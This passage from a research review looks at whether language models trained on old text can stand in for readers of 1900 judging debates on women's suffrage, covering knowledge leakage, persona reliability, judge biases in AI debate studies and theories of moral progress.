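| GPT-1900, instruction-tuned | 5.6 | 13.5 | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| TimeCapsuleLLM | 0.0 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

No model recalled more than 0.1% of later events by the strict standard or 0.9% by the relaxed one. The 0.1% is one event out of 1,168, apparently the founding of the International Labour Organization in 1919. Luo and colleagues have not found the document it came from.

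These figures are weaker evidence against leakage than they seem, because a model that recalls little about its own period will also recall little of what leaked. The tuned TypewriterLM strictly recalled about one in sixteen of the events before 1913, which its training text could easily have covered. If leaked documents described sixteen later events just as fully, one would expect about one correct answer, and the test found one. This calculation is rough, but it shows that a leakage rate of 0.1% is compatible with considerably more leaked text than the figure implies.

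TimeCapsuleLLM, the extreme case, recalled no later events, but it also recalled almost no earlier ones, so its clean score doesn't show that later knowledge was kept out. Luo and colleagues note elsewhere that a version of this Victorian model still writes "Digitized by Google".

Talkie got 0.0% on the strict standard although it clearly has some knowledge of Roosevelt and the United Nations, perhaps partly because leaked knowledge tends to come out garbled. In an earlier run, the tuned talkie correctly dated the start of the New Deal to 1933 but attributed it to a national economic council that Congress never set up. A marker could reasonably fail that answer, but a judge with a garbled memory of the New Deal still has information from after 1930.

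Tuning raised talkie's relaxed recall of later events from 0.3% to 0.9%. Its recall of earlier events rose more steeply, from 8.8% to 53.3%, so tuning more likely helped talkie express what it had already learned than passed on modern facts from Claude.

If that is right, more capable models will reveal more of whatever leaked into their training text. Luo and colleagues expect leakage to become a bigger problem as these models grow. A moral retrodiction test needs a larger model than any available now, so its judge would also be better at using any later volumes that slipped into its training data.

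### Whether a persona can ignore what it knows

A period persona can be a fair judge only if the instruction to ignore later knowledge works. *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* (2025) tested this by telling three modern models to answer as if their knowledge stopped at an earlier date. The instruction counted as successful if it changed the model's answer to the one that fitted the date or, for word meanings, moved the answer closer to the older meaning.

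The instruction worked in about 82.5% of cases when the question asked directly for a fact that had changed, such as who was president, and in 70.0% of cases for words whose meaning had changed. It worked in just 19.2% of cases when later events only influenced the right answer. For example, the correct answer for a model with a pretended cut-off of 2018 is that the Tokyo Olympics would take place in 2020, as planned. The question doesn't mention the pandemic that delayed them to 2021, so the model has to connect the pandemic to its answer without a cue.

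Most questions in a suffrage debate are of this last kind, such as whether wives will vote as their husbands do. An instruction to forget the reform doesn't specify which other beliefs the model should forget.

Models that reason before answering did much better on these causal questions. DeepSeek-R1 succeeded about 71% of the time and OpenAI's o3 about 51%, compared with 14% for DeepSeek-V3 and 17% for GPT-4o. This improvement would strengthen the case for using personas if it held for other kinds of question, but it may not.

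Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, gave nine models more than 470 forecasting questions about events of 2023 to 2025 and told them to use only what was known before January 2023. The models' training data extended past some of these events but not others. If the instruction worked, the models would forecast both groups of events about equally well. It closed 48% of the gap in performance between the two groups, and only 33% on politics and world affairs, perhaps because such events get so much coverage.

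Difficulty alone is a poor explanation for the models' less accurate predictions of events they had no knowledge of. Li and colleagues checked this with questions from late 2024, which fell before DeepSeek-V3.2's cut-off and after GPT-5.1's. DeepSeek's average squared error was 0.136 and GPT-5.1's was 0.204, although the two were about equally accurate on events that neither could have known.

In this study, the reasoning models had larger gaps than the others, at 0.097 against 0.067 when all the models wrote out their reasoning. Yet their explanations were the least likely to mention anything after the pretended cut-off, with 98.8% containing no such reference. The absence of anachronisms in a persona's explanation is therefore weak evidence that later knowledge did not affect its verdict.

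The two studies seem to disagree about reasoning models because they measured different things. A model can work out from the four-year schedule that the Olympics after 2016 were due in 2020, even if it knows they were held in 2021. There is no such rule for estimating how likely an election result seemed two years earlier, so knowing the result can bias the estimate towards it. A verdict on suffrage is more like the election estimate, because there is no rule for working out how persuasive an argument would have seemed in 1900.

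These studies concern facts and forecasts. In *Can LLMs Ignore What They Know?*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested ratings, which are closer to a judge's opinion because they have no correct answer. They wrote personas who knew little about a subject, such as food supplements, and told each persona that it had never heard of a particular item. The persona then rated that item and an invented one with a similar name on a seven-point scale. For example, psyllium husk, a real supplement, was paired with the invented "Psyllyer humb". If the model's knowledge of the real item did not affect the persona's ratings, the two should be about the same.

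The personas never claimed to know a real item when asked, in 96 questions to each of two models. Yet across five models from OpenAI and Google, personas rated real items with a good record 0.32 points higher than their invented counterparts (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 0.41). An expert persona rated good items at least 2.8 points higher than bad ones, so this effect is comparatively small. Some of it may come from the names, since a made-up word can sound less trustworthy than a real one, and the researchers had no ratings from people who really knew nothing about the items.

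For items with a bad record, the average difference was close to zero because two opposite effects nearly cancelled out. Personas rated real items 0.36 points below their twins when the question was about a documented hazard and 0.44 points above them when it was about a company or organisation. Lee and colleagues noticed this split only after seeing the results, so it needs to be replicated. Still, it suggests that leakage can push a persona's opinions in either direction, depending on how the experimenter words the question.

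### Later morals without later facts

Luo and colleagues concede that their tests may miss social values from after 1913, because finding them would require eliciting particular answers and judging each one. A program can search for the name and date of a fact such as the Civil Rights Act, but an assumption, such as that a wife's opinions are her own, has no name or date to search for.

A judge could therefore pass every factual test and still hold later morals. Suppose a library catalogues a copy of Mary Wollstonecraft's *A Vindication of the Rights of Woman* under 1792, but the copy has an introduction from 1929. The introduction is only about Wollstonecraft's life and mentions nothing after 1797, but its author assumes she was right. A model trained on this copy learns of no later events from it, so HISTORY-EVENT finds nothing. Luo and colleagues acknowledge a version of this problem,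 that even a correct answer about an event before the cut-off may come from a modern account.

Later values could also influence which period texts end up in the training data. People born after the suffrage laws decided which old books to keep, reprint and scan. If they preserved John Stuart Mill's *The Subjection of Women* more carefully than the pamphlets against it, arguments for reform would make up a larger share of the training text than of what people read in 1900. A date filter could not correct this, because all the texts are from the period. Nobody seems to have measured the effect.

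*Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) trained small models on Polish text from before 1918. Given a period phrase about "the Jewish question in Galicia", one of them continued with a hostile stock figure of the time, a Jewish tavern-keeper who spreads drunkenness. The paper treats such output as evidence that the model learned the period's writing without sanitising it, but also says that the prompt named the topic. Prejudiced output like this shows that a model has learned the old attitudes, but it doesn't rule out later ones, because a language model can continue one prompt as a bigot would and the next as a reformer would.

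There is evidence that recent values do reach personas. Daryani, Bogen and Daepp (2026), in *Accurate in space, unreliable in time*, asked four recent models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, how the people of 40 countries would answer ten questions on matters such as religion, obedience and national pride. They compared the answers with the World Values Survey, which put the same questions to real people between about 1999 and 2023. The models' answers captured only part of the change over those years and rarely reproduced reversals in a country's values. They also showed change where there had been little.

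These models had to estimate a whole population's answers, which is a different task from playing one schoolmaster. Still, the period was recent, and the surveys that documented it were probably in their training data. If a model understates how much changed over twenty well-recorded years, it could easily make the values of 1900 too much like today's.

### What could detect later values

The most direct check on a model's values is to compare its answers with opinion polls from its own period. Yakura and colleagues did something close to this with the earliest available polls. Talkie's answers were on the same side as the polls on five of eight moral questions, and on the opposite side from GPT-5.5's on ten of twelve.

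These results make large-scale leakage of present-day values into talkie unlikely, because a model that had absorbed those values would have agreed with GPT-5.5 far more often. Talkie can have agreed with GPT-5.5 on at most two of the three questions where it disagreed with the polls. On at least one question, then, the mid-twentieth-century public agreed with GPT-5.5 and talkie did not, which is the opposite of what leakage would produce. But counting agreements would miss a leak that weakened a view without reversing it, such as one that cut a model's opposition to working wives from 90% of its answers to 60%.

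Polls also began too late for the suffrage question, but experimenters could use them to test the method of building judges. Two of the Ranke-4B models have cut-offs of 1939 and 1946, when Gallup was already asking about married women's work. If those models matched the polls of their own years, that would be some reason to trust a model that the same team built in the same way with an earlier cut-off.

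Experimenters could also compare the period model with a twin trained on modern text, like the one Levine and colleagues made for talkie. They could put the same moral questions to both models and use likelihood scoring to measure how much the answers differ. Leakage of modern values into the period model would make the difference smaller. But nobody knows how large the difference would be without leakage, so a single comparison can't show how much leakage there was.

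The Chinese experiment with added court records suggests a way around this problem. A team could train several small models on the same old text, adding a different known amount of post-1918 writing to each, and measure how far each amount moves the answers on women's rights towards the twin's. That would at least show how much contamination matters. Training several small models takes little compute by current standards, but nobody seems to have done this for values.

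Comparing a base model with its post-trained version shows what post-training changed. The base and post-trained versions of both talkie and TypewriterLM are public, so anyone can make this comparison. If tuning moved talkie's answers about women towards present-day views but left TypewriterLM's unchanged, Claude's grading would be the likely cause, because TypewriterLM learned its answers from old documents. The comparison can't detect later knowledge or values that entered during pretraining, because the base model has them too. Tuning also made talkie far better at answering questions of any kind, so a changed answer about women might reflect better comprehension of the question rather than a change in values.

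An experimenter could also adapt the invented twins of Lee and colleagues, using reforms that failed as the comparison. Women's suffrage and a single tax on land both had serious supporters in 1900, but only suffrage became law. A judge influenced by hindsight should tend to rate reforms that later passed above those that failed, even before it has read any debate. The check would need dozens of pairs, because the two reforms in a pair differ in much more than whether they passed. Even then, the reforms that passed may already have been more popular in 1900, in which case a judge without hindsight would prefer them too.

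## Whether simulated judges respond to argument as people do

Suppose a simulated reader of 1900 opposes women's suffrage before a debate and supports it afterwards, and no leaked knowledge explains the change. The change could still have several causes, and the verdict would look the same for each. The debaters' arguments may have persuaded the judge, as a moral retrodiction test requires. The judge may instead have drifted back to the underlying model's default answer, as it would have done without hearing the other side. Or it may have picked the side with the longer or more polished speeches, whatever they argued.

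A simulated judge should change its mind about as often as people do, and for similar reasons. It doesn't need to be an ideal reasoner, since real readers' opinions also drift and real readers also defer to others. Researchers can't check this against the readers of 1900, but they can compare how models and people living now respond to the same debates.

### What debate did for people

In October 2026 Carro and colleagues published a study of this kind, with 507 human judges and more than 75,000 verdicts from models. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, each with one true and one false, on ten scientific subjects that most people know little about, such as mirror-image molecules and supersonic aircraft. For each pair, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued, one for each statement, and each copy had three turns of up to 100 words.

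Each person first chose between two general beliefs, for example that supersonic aircraft exist or that nobody has built a reliable one. The researchers balanced the groups so that about half the people started with the true belief. Each person then chose between the two narrower statements being debated, read the debate and, in the main experiment, chose again.

The main result comes from the 92 people who judged alone and answered the same question twice. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, a gain that would appear by chance only about 3% of the time if debate had no effect. About 21% switched from the wrong answer to the right one, and only 4% switched the other way. This looks like persuasion, because people answering at random the second time would have switched from right to wrong much more often. A difference in writing skill can't easily explain the gain either, because the same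 model wrote both sides.

The arguments were useful only when the AI adviser had an opponent. With a single adviser arguing for one answer, people's accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, while their average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100.

Debate helped only modestly. People who started with the false general belief improved from 20.0% to 44.4% accuracy, so they were still wrong more often than right. The group was small, and its gain alone was not statistically significant.

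### The same debates before language models

Carro and colleagues gave the debates to five commercial models and three small open ones. In one condition, they did not alter the models' beliefs. In another, the prompt gave the model a general belief, true or false, and asked it to answer from that point of view but change its mind if the debate offered strong enough reasons. The table shows the percentage of correct answers. For people, the last two columns cover those who already held the false belief.

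| Judge | Own beliefs, before | Own beliefs, after | False general belief, before | False general belief, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3 | 57.6 | 20.0 | 44.4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9 | 90.4 | 16.7 | 5.6 |
| GPT-4o | 86.4 | 84.9 | 17.7 | 26.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9 | 96.0 | 6.1 | 7.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8 | 91.3 | 3.5 | 20.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3 | 79.0 | 13.1 | 8.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74.4 | 62.8 | 25.2 | 32.5 |
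| Qwen 2.5 7B | 68.2 | 58.6 | 44.7 | 13.5 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3 | 47.5 | 11.3 | 17.5 |

When the commercial models judged with their own beliefs, they already knew most of the answers. Only GPT-5.2 improved by a statistically significant amount, and Claude Sonnet 4's decline could be due to chance. The researchers suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks, and less when it has to overturn a belief.

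The results for false beliefs matter more for a moral retrodiction test, because the judge in such a test must start with a mistaken view. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy improved by 17 percentage points, the most of any model, compared with 24 for people. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Qwen became less accurate. If a judge like GPT-5.2 played an opponent of suffrage, a good debate might leave it more opposed. An experimenter could easily mistake that for evidence that argument would have made readers in 1900 more opposed, when the model was only following its prompt more closely. The researchers warn that the instructions to hold a belief and to revise it may have conflicted.

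The assigned beliefs were also more consistent than real people's. Before the debate, people's general beliefs matched their answers to the narrower question 67% of the time, compared with 87% for models. A real schoolmaster who opposed women's suffrage might still have thought that women voted sensibly in local elections, and a debater could argue from that belief. A persona that opposes every related claim gives the debater fewer shared beliefs to argue from.

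Stated confidence helped identify the persuaded judges among people, but not among judges simulated with Claude Sonnet 4. After a debate, people's accuracy was 61% overall and 74% among those who rated their confidence at 75 or more. The simulated judges' confidence followed their assigned beliefs. Those assigned a false belief reported less confidence when they gave the right answer than when they gave the wrong one.

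### Judges of about talkie's size

The three small models in the last rows of the table are the closest in size to TypewriterLM and talkie. When assigned no belief, all three were less accurate after the debate than before it, although only Gemma's drop was statistically significant.

Much of the fall came from the order of the speeches. Carro and colleagues showed each debate in both orders. Llama was right 83.3% of the time when the true side came first and 42.4% when it came second. For Gemma, the figures were 67.7% and 27.3%. Both models therefore picked whichever side came first about 70% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4 showed no such preference.

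If simulated judges tend to favor the side that speaks first, or the side that speaks last, an experimenter can run every suffrage debate in both orders so that this preference cancels out in the average. But if the preference decides most verdicts, the average will be close to an even split whatever the debaters argue, and the experimenter could easily mistake this for a divided public.

Period-trained models could judge better than these three in one respect, because their training text doesn't contain the answers and a debate can therefore give them more new information. Otherwise there is little reason to expect them to judge better, because they are worse at following text than modern models of similar size.

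### Why accuracy is not likeness

Rahman and colleagues got a much more favourable result with persona judges in their study of COVID-19 claims. They recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views and half with sceptical ones, to judge 448 debates between copies of GPT-4o. The debaters could cite reference sources, and the judges could question them between turns. Human accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1%, and the two groups improved by nearly the same amount.

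The researchers then gave GPT-4o personas based on the participants, including their age, education, politics and beliefs about vaccines and masks. With these personas, it was right 78.5% of the time when the debaters knew the persona and 77.3% when they didn't. Without a persona, it was right 69.8% of the time.

Several differences could explain why these personas did so well while the judges in the 2026 study often kept their wrong answers. An assigned belief in that study directly favoured the wrong answer, whereas a sceptical view of vaccines doesn't settle whether a particular claim about cloth masks is true. A COVID persona therefore left the model freer to draw on its training. GPT-4o's training text also included plenty about the pandemic. Rahman and colleagues compared the AI judges by their accuracy at the end, which doesn't separate the effect of the debate from that of prior training.

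A judge that is more accurate than people is not judging as they do. On the same debates, the persona judges agreed with the human judges 66.1% of the time, slightly less than GPT-4o without a persona, at 67.9%. Some of this agreement is coincidence. The persona judges were right 78.5% of the time and the human judges 70.1%, so they would agree on about 61% of true-or-false claims even if their mistakes were unrelated. For GPT-4o without a persona, the figure is about 58%. On this rough calculation, GPT-4o with personas agreed with people about five points more often than coincidence would produce, and GPT-4o without one about ten. When there was only one adviser, however, personas raised the model's agreement with people from 52.2% to 64.7%.

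A judge more accurate than people is useful for overseeing AI systems, but it would distort a moral retrodiction test by making debate seem to correct more errors than it would have corrected in real readers.

### Movement without an opponent

In *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, Jang, Min and colleagues (2026) tested separately whether models reproduce the opinions of the people they represent and whether discussion changes the simulated opinions. They created 640 Korean personas, balanced by sex, age, education and region, and asked them eight policy questions from national surveys.

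The personas represented Korean opinion poorly. With GPT-6-sol, the study's main model, the answers for each demographic group differed from the survey by 29 percentage points on average. When the survey showed one group favouring a policy more than another, the personas got the direction right in 49 of 110 comparisons, no better than guessing. Their answers were also too alike. On the original questionnaires, two personas of the same sex, age, education and region chose the same pair of options 46 to 47% of the time, compared with 4 to 8% for two real people.

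The researchers then had the personas discuss a question for three rounds in groups of six, with three on each side. After each round, they privately asked every persona for its position. The discussions looked convincing, with personas answering one another and giving more reasons as they went on. Between 35% and 50% of the personas changed sides.

To find out what caused the changes, the researchers ran the groups again with each persona seeing only its own earlier contributions. The groups' final opinions were nearly the same. For example, an average of 5.70 of the six personas ended up putting the environment before economic growth, whether or not they saw one another's contributions. In five of the six models tested, the average difference was less than half a persona per group. Seeing the others' contributions had some effect, mostly on the one question where the personas were fairly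 evenly divided.

The groups' starting positions also made little difference. On six of seven questions, groups finished close together whether they began unanimously on one side, unanimously on the other or evenly split. Drift would produce this pattern, which also fits earlier work cited by Jang and colleagues in which simulated partisans moved towards the underlying model's own position.

The experiment doesn't show why the personas changed their answers. Writing out reasons may have changed them, as it can change a person's. It's also possible that the usual arguments were already in the models' training text, so having another persona repeat them added nothing. This would be a serious problem for the suffrage debate. A schoolmaster in Leeds might never have read a good case for votes for women, so a debate could present him with new arguments. A model playing him would already have been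 trained on such a case if its training text included Mill's *The Subjection of Women*.

### Telling the judge what it believes

Jang and colleagues tried to stop personas drifting by adding one line to the prompt for each persona's first speech, naming the side it had chosen in the survey. With GPT-6-sol, the share of personas that changed sides fell from 48% to zero. In the other five models, it fell from 40–49% to 1–15%. Assigning sides based on real survey results, instead of the persona's own answer, had a similar but somewhat weaker effect.

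This was not apparent from the transcripts. Groups in which nobody changed sides scored at least as well for reasoning, respect and replying to others as groups in which many did. The researchers can't tell whether the reminder gave the persona something like a conviction or whether the model treated it as an instruction.

An experimenter who tells the judge its period's opinion may also be deciding the verdict. A prompt such as "You are a schoolmaster in Leeds in 1900 and you oppose votes for women" could keep the judge opposed however good the case for reform. If the prompt left out the opinion, a present-day model could drift to its own default, which is surely in favour of women's suffrage. In both cases the debate would have little effect on the verdict.

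A period-trained model avoids part of this difficulty because its default opinions come from old text, so it doesn't need to be reminded what people thought then. If it drifts, it should at least drift toward an opinion that writers of the period held, but its final answer would still not reflect the debate.

A judge who only reads may be less rigid than these personas, because it has made no speeches to stay consistent with. The reminder seems to have worked through the speeches each persona then made. When the researchers hid a persona's own speeches before asking for its position, 47% of the personas changed sides again. Hiding the speeches of another persona on the same side made no difference. However, the models that judged alone in the 2026 study by Carro and colleagues had also made no speeches, and most of them kept to their assigned beliefs.

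Sturgeon and colleagues' prompted and lightly fine-tuned personas, by contrast, gave up their opinions too easily. A persona can evidently hold its opinions too firmly or too loosely, depending on the subject and the wording of the prompt.

### A real panel for comparison

Researchers can check a simulated judge against real people who gave their opinions before and after hearing arguments. In 2017 a panel of 471 South Koreans considered whether the country should finish building two nuclear reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6. They answered surveys at the start, again after studying the case for each side, and again after a three-day meeting.

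Among panel members who took a side, support for finishing the reactors was 57.0% at the start, 59.3% after the study period and 59.2% at the end. Meanwhile, the share of members who were undecided fell from 35.8% to 3.3%. Argument therefore helped many people make up their minds but hardly changed the balance between the sides. A simulated judge that must answer yes or no could not show this fall in indecision.

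Jang and colleagues built 498 personas for each of six models, based on real respondents to the panel's first survey. The personas read short summaries of both sides, then held discussions in groups of six. Initial support for finishing the reactors ranged from 28.7% to 89.0%, depending on the model. Final support ranged from 30.6% to 49.1%, so a majority of personas opposed finishing the reactors in all six models, whereas a clear majority of the real panel supported it. When the personas could not hear one another, the final figures differed by at most nine points.

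Telling each persona how its real counterpart had first answered brought the results closer to the panel's, mostly because the personas took the side they were given. Many had chosen the other side after reading the summaries, and 88% to 100% of those ended up on the side in the prompt.

All six models correctly named the panel's recommendation when asked directly, but their personas voted the other way. Knowing how a question turned out evidently doesn't always shift a persona towards that outcome. Replacing the reactors' name with an invented one brought no model more than two points closer to the panel.

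The researchers also showed each persona the same argument against its position under different labels. With GPT-6-sol, 92.6% of personas changed sides when the prompt presented the argument as their own last statement, 74.5% when it had no label, 33.5% when it came from an expert and 18.1% when it came from another participant. The argument's content can't account for these differences. People also care who is speaking, but a judge this sensitive to labels could decide a suffrage debate based on how the prompt introduces the debaters.

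The comparison with the panel is a little unfair to the models. The simulation left out the real meeting's expert presentations and time for questions. The researchers had also switched off the models' step-by-step reasoning, and a reasoning model might weigh the arguments better. But the models came from current families, and their discussions looked perfectly good.

### When the question is a moral one

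The judge's prior beliefs seem to matter even more in debates on moral questions. For *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) held debates on 145 subjective questions, most of them moral dilemmas. Four models took turns as debaters and argued both sides of each question. The judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, had no persona and was told to be objective.

When the debaters wrote their speeches simultaneously, the judge gave 24 verdicts on each question, and on average 84.5% of them favored the same side. If every verdict had been a coin toss, the more frequent side would have received about 58%. Who was arguing therefore made little difference. The researchers conclude that the judge's prior beliefs played a large part, but they didn't measure those beliefs, and some of the dilemmas were fairly clear-cut, so one side may have had the better case.

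The study's results also indicate that the judge was not just rewarding good writing, at least as GPT-5-chat assessed it. The researchers first asked each debater the questions several times to find out which answers it gave consistently. Debaters won more often when they argued for their own answer than when they argued against it, even though GPT-5-chat rated the same debater's arguments against its own answer as clearer and more relevant.

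Carro and colleagues take this as support for the idea behind debate, that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. Shared moral opinions could also explain the result, since the judge and the debaters had learned from much the same text and probably agreed on many moral questions. A debater that argued for its own answer was then often arguing for the judge's answer too, and would have won more often even if its arguments were no better.

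Either explanation would affect a test on suffrage. Present-day debaters presumably favour votes for women, so the one opposing reform would be arguing against its own default. If that weakens its case, the arguments will favour reform regardless of the judge. If debaters win mainly because they share the judge's opinions, a present-day judge would also lean towards reform, but a period-trained judge might not.

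### Swayed by style

A faithful simulation of human judges should share their weaknesses. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan et al., 2026) reports an experiment in which 369 people each read one AI debate about which of two suspects had committed a crime in a detective story. In most of the debates, one side used a rhetorical trick: extra length, technical jargon, a logical fallacy, or framing that anchored the reader to an early piece of information. That side argued for the real culprit in some debates and for an innocent suspect in others.

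The tricks moved verdicts towards the side that used them by an average of 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). All four seemed to have similar effects, but none was statistically significant on its own. The average may overstate their usual effect, because the researchers kept only debates in which the trick had moved at least one of six AI models towards the side that used it and none towards the other side.

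Speaking order had a larger effect. People identified the culprit 63% of the time when the side accusing the culprit spoke first, and 41% when it spoke second. They therefore picked the first speaker about 61% of the time, compared with about 70% for Llama and Gemma in the science debates. The comparison is rough because the stories and formats differed. In the debates on moral dilemmas, Claude 3.5 Haiku favoured the second speaker when that speaker could read and answer the first speech in the same round. Speaking order can affect both human and simulated judges, but not necessarily in the same direction.

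People who gave reasons based on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for those who gave other reasons. Liu and colleagues suggest that directing judges to such evidence might help. An experimenter could give a simulated reader of 1900 the same advice, but this would make it more careful than most real readers, who had no such guidance when they read about suffrage in the newspaper.

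Nobody has measured how easily length, scholarly vocabulary or the order of speeches swayed readers in 1900. They read different prose from ours, and a style that now seems pompous may have seemed authoritative then. An experimenter can measure how much a simulated judge responds to style, but has no measurements from the period to compare with the result.

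## Whether a verdict for reform would show anything about moral progress

Suppose an experimenter solved all of these problems and had a judge that reacted to a suffrage debate exactly as a reader of 1900 would have. Its verdict would show whether argument could have changed such a reader's mind. Whether the verdict would also be evidence of moral progress depends partly on whether there are moral truths.

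Moral realists think that some moral claims are true regardless of what anyone believes. Anti-realists think there are no such truths, only the values that people and societies hold. The table compares what each side could conclude from judges who opposed women's suffrage before the debate.

| After the debate, the opponents | A realist could conclude | An anti-realist could conclude |
|---|---|---|
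| move towards suffrage | Debate can correct a moral error, if suffrage is right | Suffrage fitted things these readers already valued |
| don't move | Argument could not correct the error, or needed facts that nobody had yet | The reform needed new values or new circumstances |
| move further away | Debate made the error worse | The readers' existing values told against suffrage more strongly than they had noticed |

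The realist can assume that suffrage is right and use the verdict to assess debate, or assume that debate is reliable and use the verdict as evidence for suffrage. She can't do both with one verdict, because each conclusion would then rest on the other. AI safety researchers want to assess debate, so they have to assume the moral answer. Anyone who wants to use the verdict as evidence of moral progress needs a separate reason to trust debate.

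The anti-realist's conclusion is more modest but needs no such assumption. Suppose a reader believes that taxpayers should have a say in how Parliament spends their taxes. A debater points out that the reader's widowed neighbour pays taxes, and the reader changes his mind and decides that she should have a say too. He has made progress by his own standards, whether or not any other moral standards exist.

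### Choosing the reforms by our own values

Experimenters would choose women's suffrage for the test because they already think the reformers were right. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel (2025), in *Does the Arc of History Bend Toward Justice?*, imagines a sceptic who objects that people who accept the moral views of their own time will, almost by definition, find those views closer to correct than earlier ones. Someone raised with the values of Sparta or plantation Virginia would think that our society was the one in error.

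If Britain's suffrage campaign had failed and most people there now remembered it as a passing folly, researchers running the same debate before the same judge would still get a verdict for suffrage. They would record that debate had misled the judge, whereas we would record that it had corrected him. Nobody could tell from the transcript who was right. *ProgressGym* has the same difficulty, since it gives AI systems credit for moving in the direction that history took.

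The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson (2023) offers a reply to this objection in *Pragmatism and Moral Progress*. She proposes judging the process that changed people's values rather than the values they ended up with. If people changed their norms because they learned something, that is a reason to believe the change was progress. She names two such processes, reducing bias and trying out new ways of living.

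A debate could reduce bias because the judge has to hear objections he might never have sought out. Many people who opposed suffrage in 1900 would have agreed that hearing both sides is a good way to reach a decision, so using that as the standard depends less on present-day values than using a list of approved reforms. It still depends on them somewhat, because someone who trusts custom or scripture above argument won't agree that a judge who abandons them after an hour's reading has learned anything.

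### Random drift or a lasting direction

Schwitzgebel also suggests a way to test whether moral change has a direction at all. He imagines that a culture's values can vary on 26 scales, each running from −1 to +1. One society might put racial equality at +0.8, as a great good, and another at −0.3, because its members think they ought to favour their own race. He then compares two theories:

- **Random Walk.** Values drift. No position is hard to leave, and any trend is temporary and as likely to run one way as the other, at least when one compares cultures.
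- **Arc of History.** Values tend, slowly and with setbacks, towards the correct ones. If the correct value on some scale is +0.8, a culture that starts there should stay close by. One that starts at −0.6 might go to −0.4, −0.1, back to −0.2 and then to +0.2.

Schwitzgebel proposes deciding between them with a systematic survey of moral values across many cultures and, ideally, many centuries. Researchers would look for values that cultures rarely abandon and for trends that run the same way in different places. He admits this would be hard to do well.

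A commenter on Schwitzgebel's article pointed out that drift with momentum could look like a moral arc. Suppose a value moves one step each decade and has a 90% chance of continuing in the same direction (the numbers are invented). It will then move in one direction for ten decades at a time on average, even though nothing favours either direction. About sixty years of British movement towards votes for women would be unremarkable under these assumptions. Schwitzgebel agrees, and gives this as a reason to compare cultures, since momentum in one culture shouldn't push others in the same direction.

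Unfortunately, cultures also influence one another. According to 80,000 Hours' summary of a podcast interview, the historian Christopher Brown believes that no lasting moral campaign against slavery arose anywhere before the British one of the 1700s, which then spread through the empire and eventually the world. If so, today's near-universal condemnation of slavery is closer to one event than to two hundred separate ones. Brown thinks this history shows that abolition was not inevitable. In Asterisk's *Making Sense of Moral Change*, he traces the start of the British campaign to the political and moral climate after the American Revolution.

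Even if societies do tend to change in one direction, the change might not be moral progress. Schwitzgebel credits the philosopher François Kammerer with the example of capitalism, which might push all societies in the same direction without making them more just. Another commenter suggested that groups with wider solidarity outcompete smaller ones. *Testing Moral Progress*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, treats wealth as the main cause of such changes.

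The survey would measure where values go over centuries and whether they stay there. A debate test can't do that, because it measures the effect of argument alone on one kind of reader at one moment. But it would be hard to tell from the survey whether a trend came from argument, wealth or conquest. If debate moved simulated readers of 1900 towards suffrage, argument would at least be a possible cause of the trend. This would be true even if the reform was historically contingent, because an argument can be good enough to persuade people long before anyone organises a campaign to make them listen.

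An experimenter could borrow part of Schwitzgebel's idea and also run the debate in reverse. A judge from the 1940s, when British women had voted for decades, could read a debate on whether to take the vote away again. If judges simply favour the status quo, those from 1900 and the 1940s should be about equally hard to persuade. If the debate persuades the earlier judge to accept women's suffrage but doesn't persuade the later one to abandon it, that is weak evidence of the stickiness that the Arc of History theory predicts.

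### Anderson on argument and resistance

Anderson's account of how slavery ended makes debate look unpromising, although her idea of judging the process makes it look promising. In her view, people with unaccountable power over others tend to confuse what is right with what they want, usually without noticing. In a 2015 address, *Moral Bias and Corrective Practices*, she argues that such people won't really listen to claims from those under them until they can no longer routinely get their way. She therefore thinks change requires contention, meaning complaint, protest and resistance that disrupt the existing rules.

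In Examining Ethics' *Learning From History with Elizabeth Anderson* (2018), Anderson says that slaveholders filled volumes with the claim that the people they enslaved were happier than wage workers in the North. She argues that this claim was refuted because enslaved people kept escaping north, while no stream of free workers went south and asked to be enslaved. Similarly, she says that southern defenders of segregation were content to let people talk forever, and that only boycotts, strikes and blocked streets forced a change.

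Anderson's most relevant example is the French philosopher Condorcet, who supported both women's rights and the abolition of slavery. He wanted women to have equal rights immediately but thought that most enslaved people should wait decades. In Agnes Tam's summary of Anderson's analysis, in *Why Moral Reasoning is Insufficient for Moral Progress*, Condorcet accepted that slavery violated universal rights but imagined that freed people would form mobs and that the colonies would collapse, which allowed him to postpone acting on the principle.

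Condorcet's case also shows that a yes-or-no verdict can hide the reasons for a reform and its terms. Asked whether slavery should end, he would have answered yes, and an experimenter would have counted him as a success. But some of the arguments that led people to that answer were bad. According to *The Effects of Slavery on Enslaved People and Eighteenth-Century Antislavery Arguments*, many writers opposed slavery because they thought it degraded the minds of the enslaved, and some then used that claim against immediate abolition. Anderson (2014), in *The Quest for Free Labor*, finds that freed people who took part in disputes over the terms of their labour won more freedom than the moral arguments of many white abolitionists would have given them. A moral retrodiction test should therefore also cover the terms of a reform. A judge of 1900 might accept votes only for women over a certain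 age, as Parliament did in 1918.

Anderson argues in a 2020 article, which appeared in Portuguese as *A Epistemologia da Justiça* (Anderson, 2024), that the two sides of a dispute about justice often share their moral principles and disagree about the facts. This should help debate, since an opposing debater can check facts. But she also thinks people resist facts that threaten their group's position. An optimist about debate expects a schoolmaster who opposes women's suffrage to change his mind when a debater shows that women already vote sensibly in local elections, but Anderson would expect him to find a reason why local elections are different.

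### What a judge with nothing to lose can show

Anderson's account predicts that debate will persuade few comfortable judges, such as married men who already had the vote in 1900. A moral retrodiction test seems well suited to checking this. If a fair debate persuaded most of them, the prediction would be wrong, and if it persuaded hardly any, her view would gain some support.

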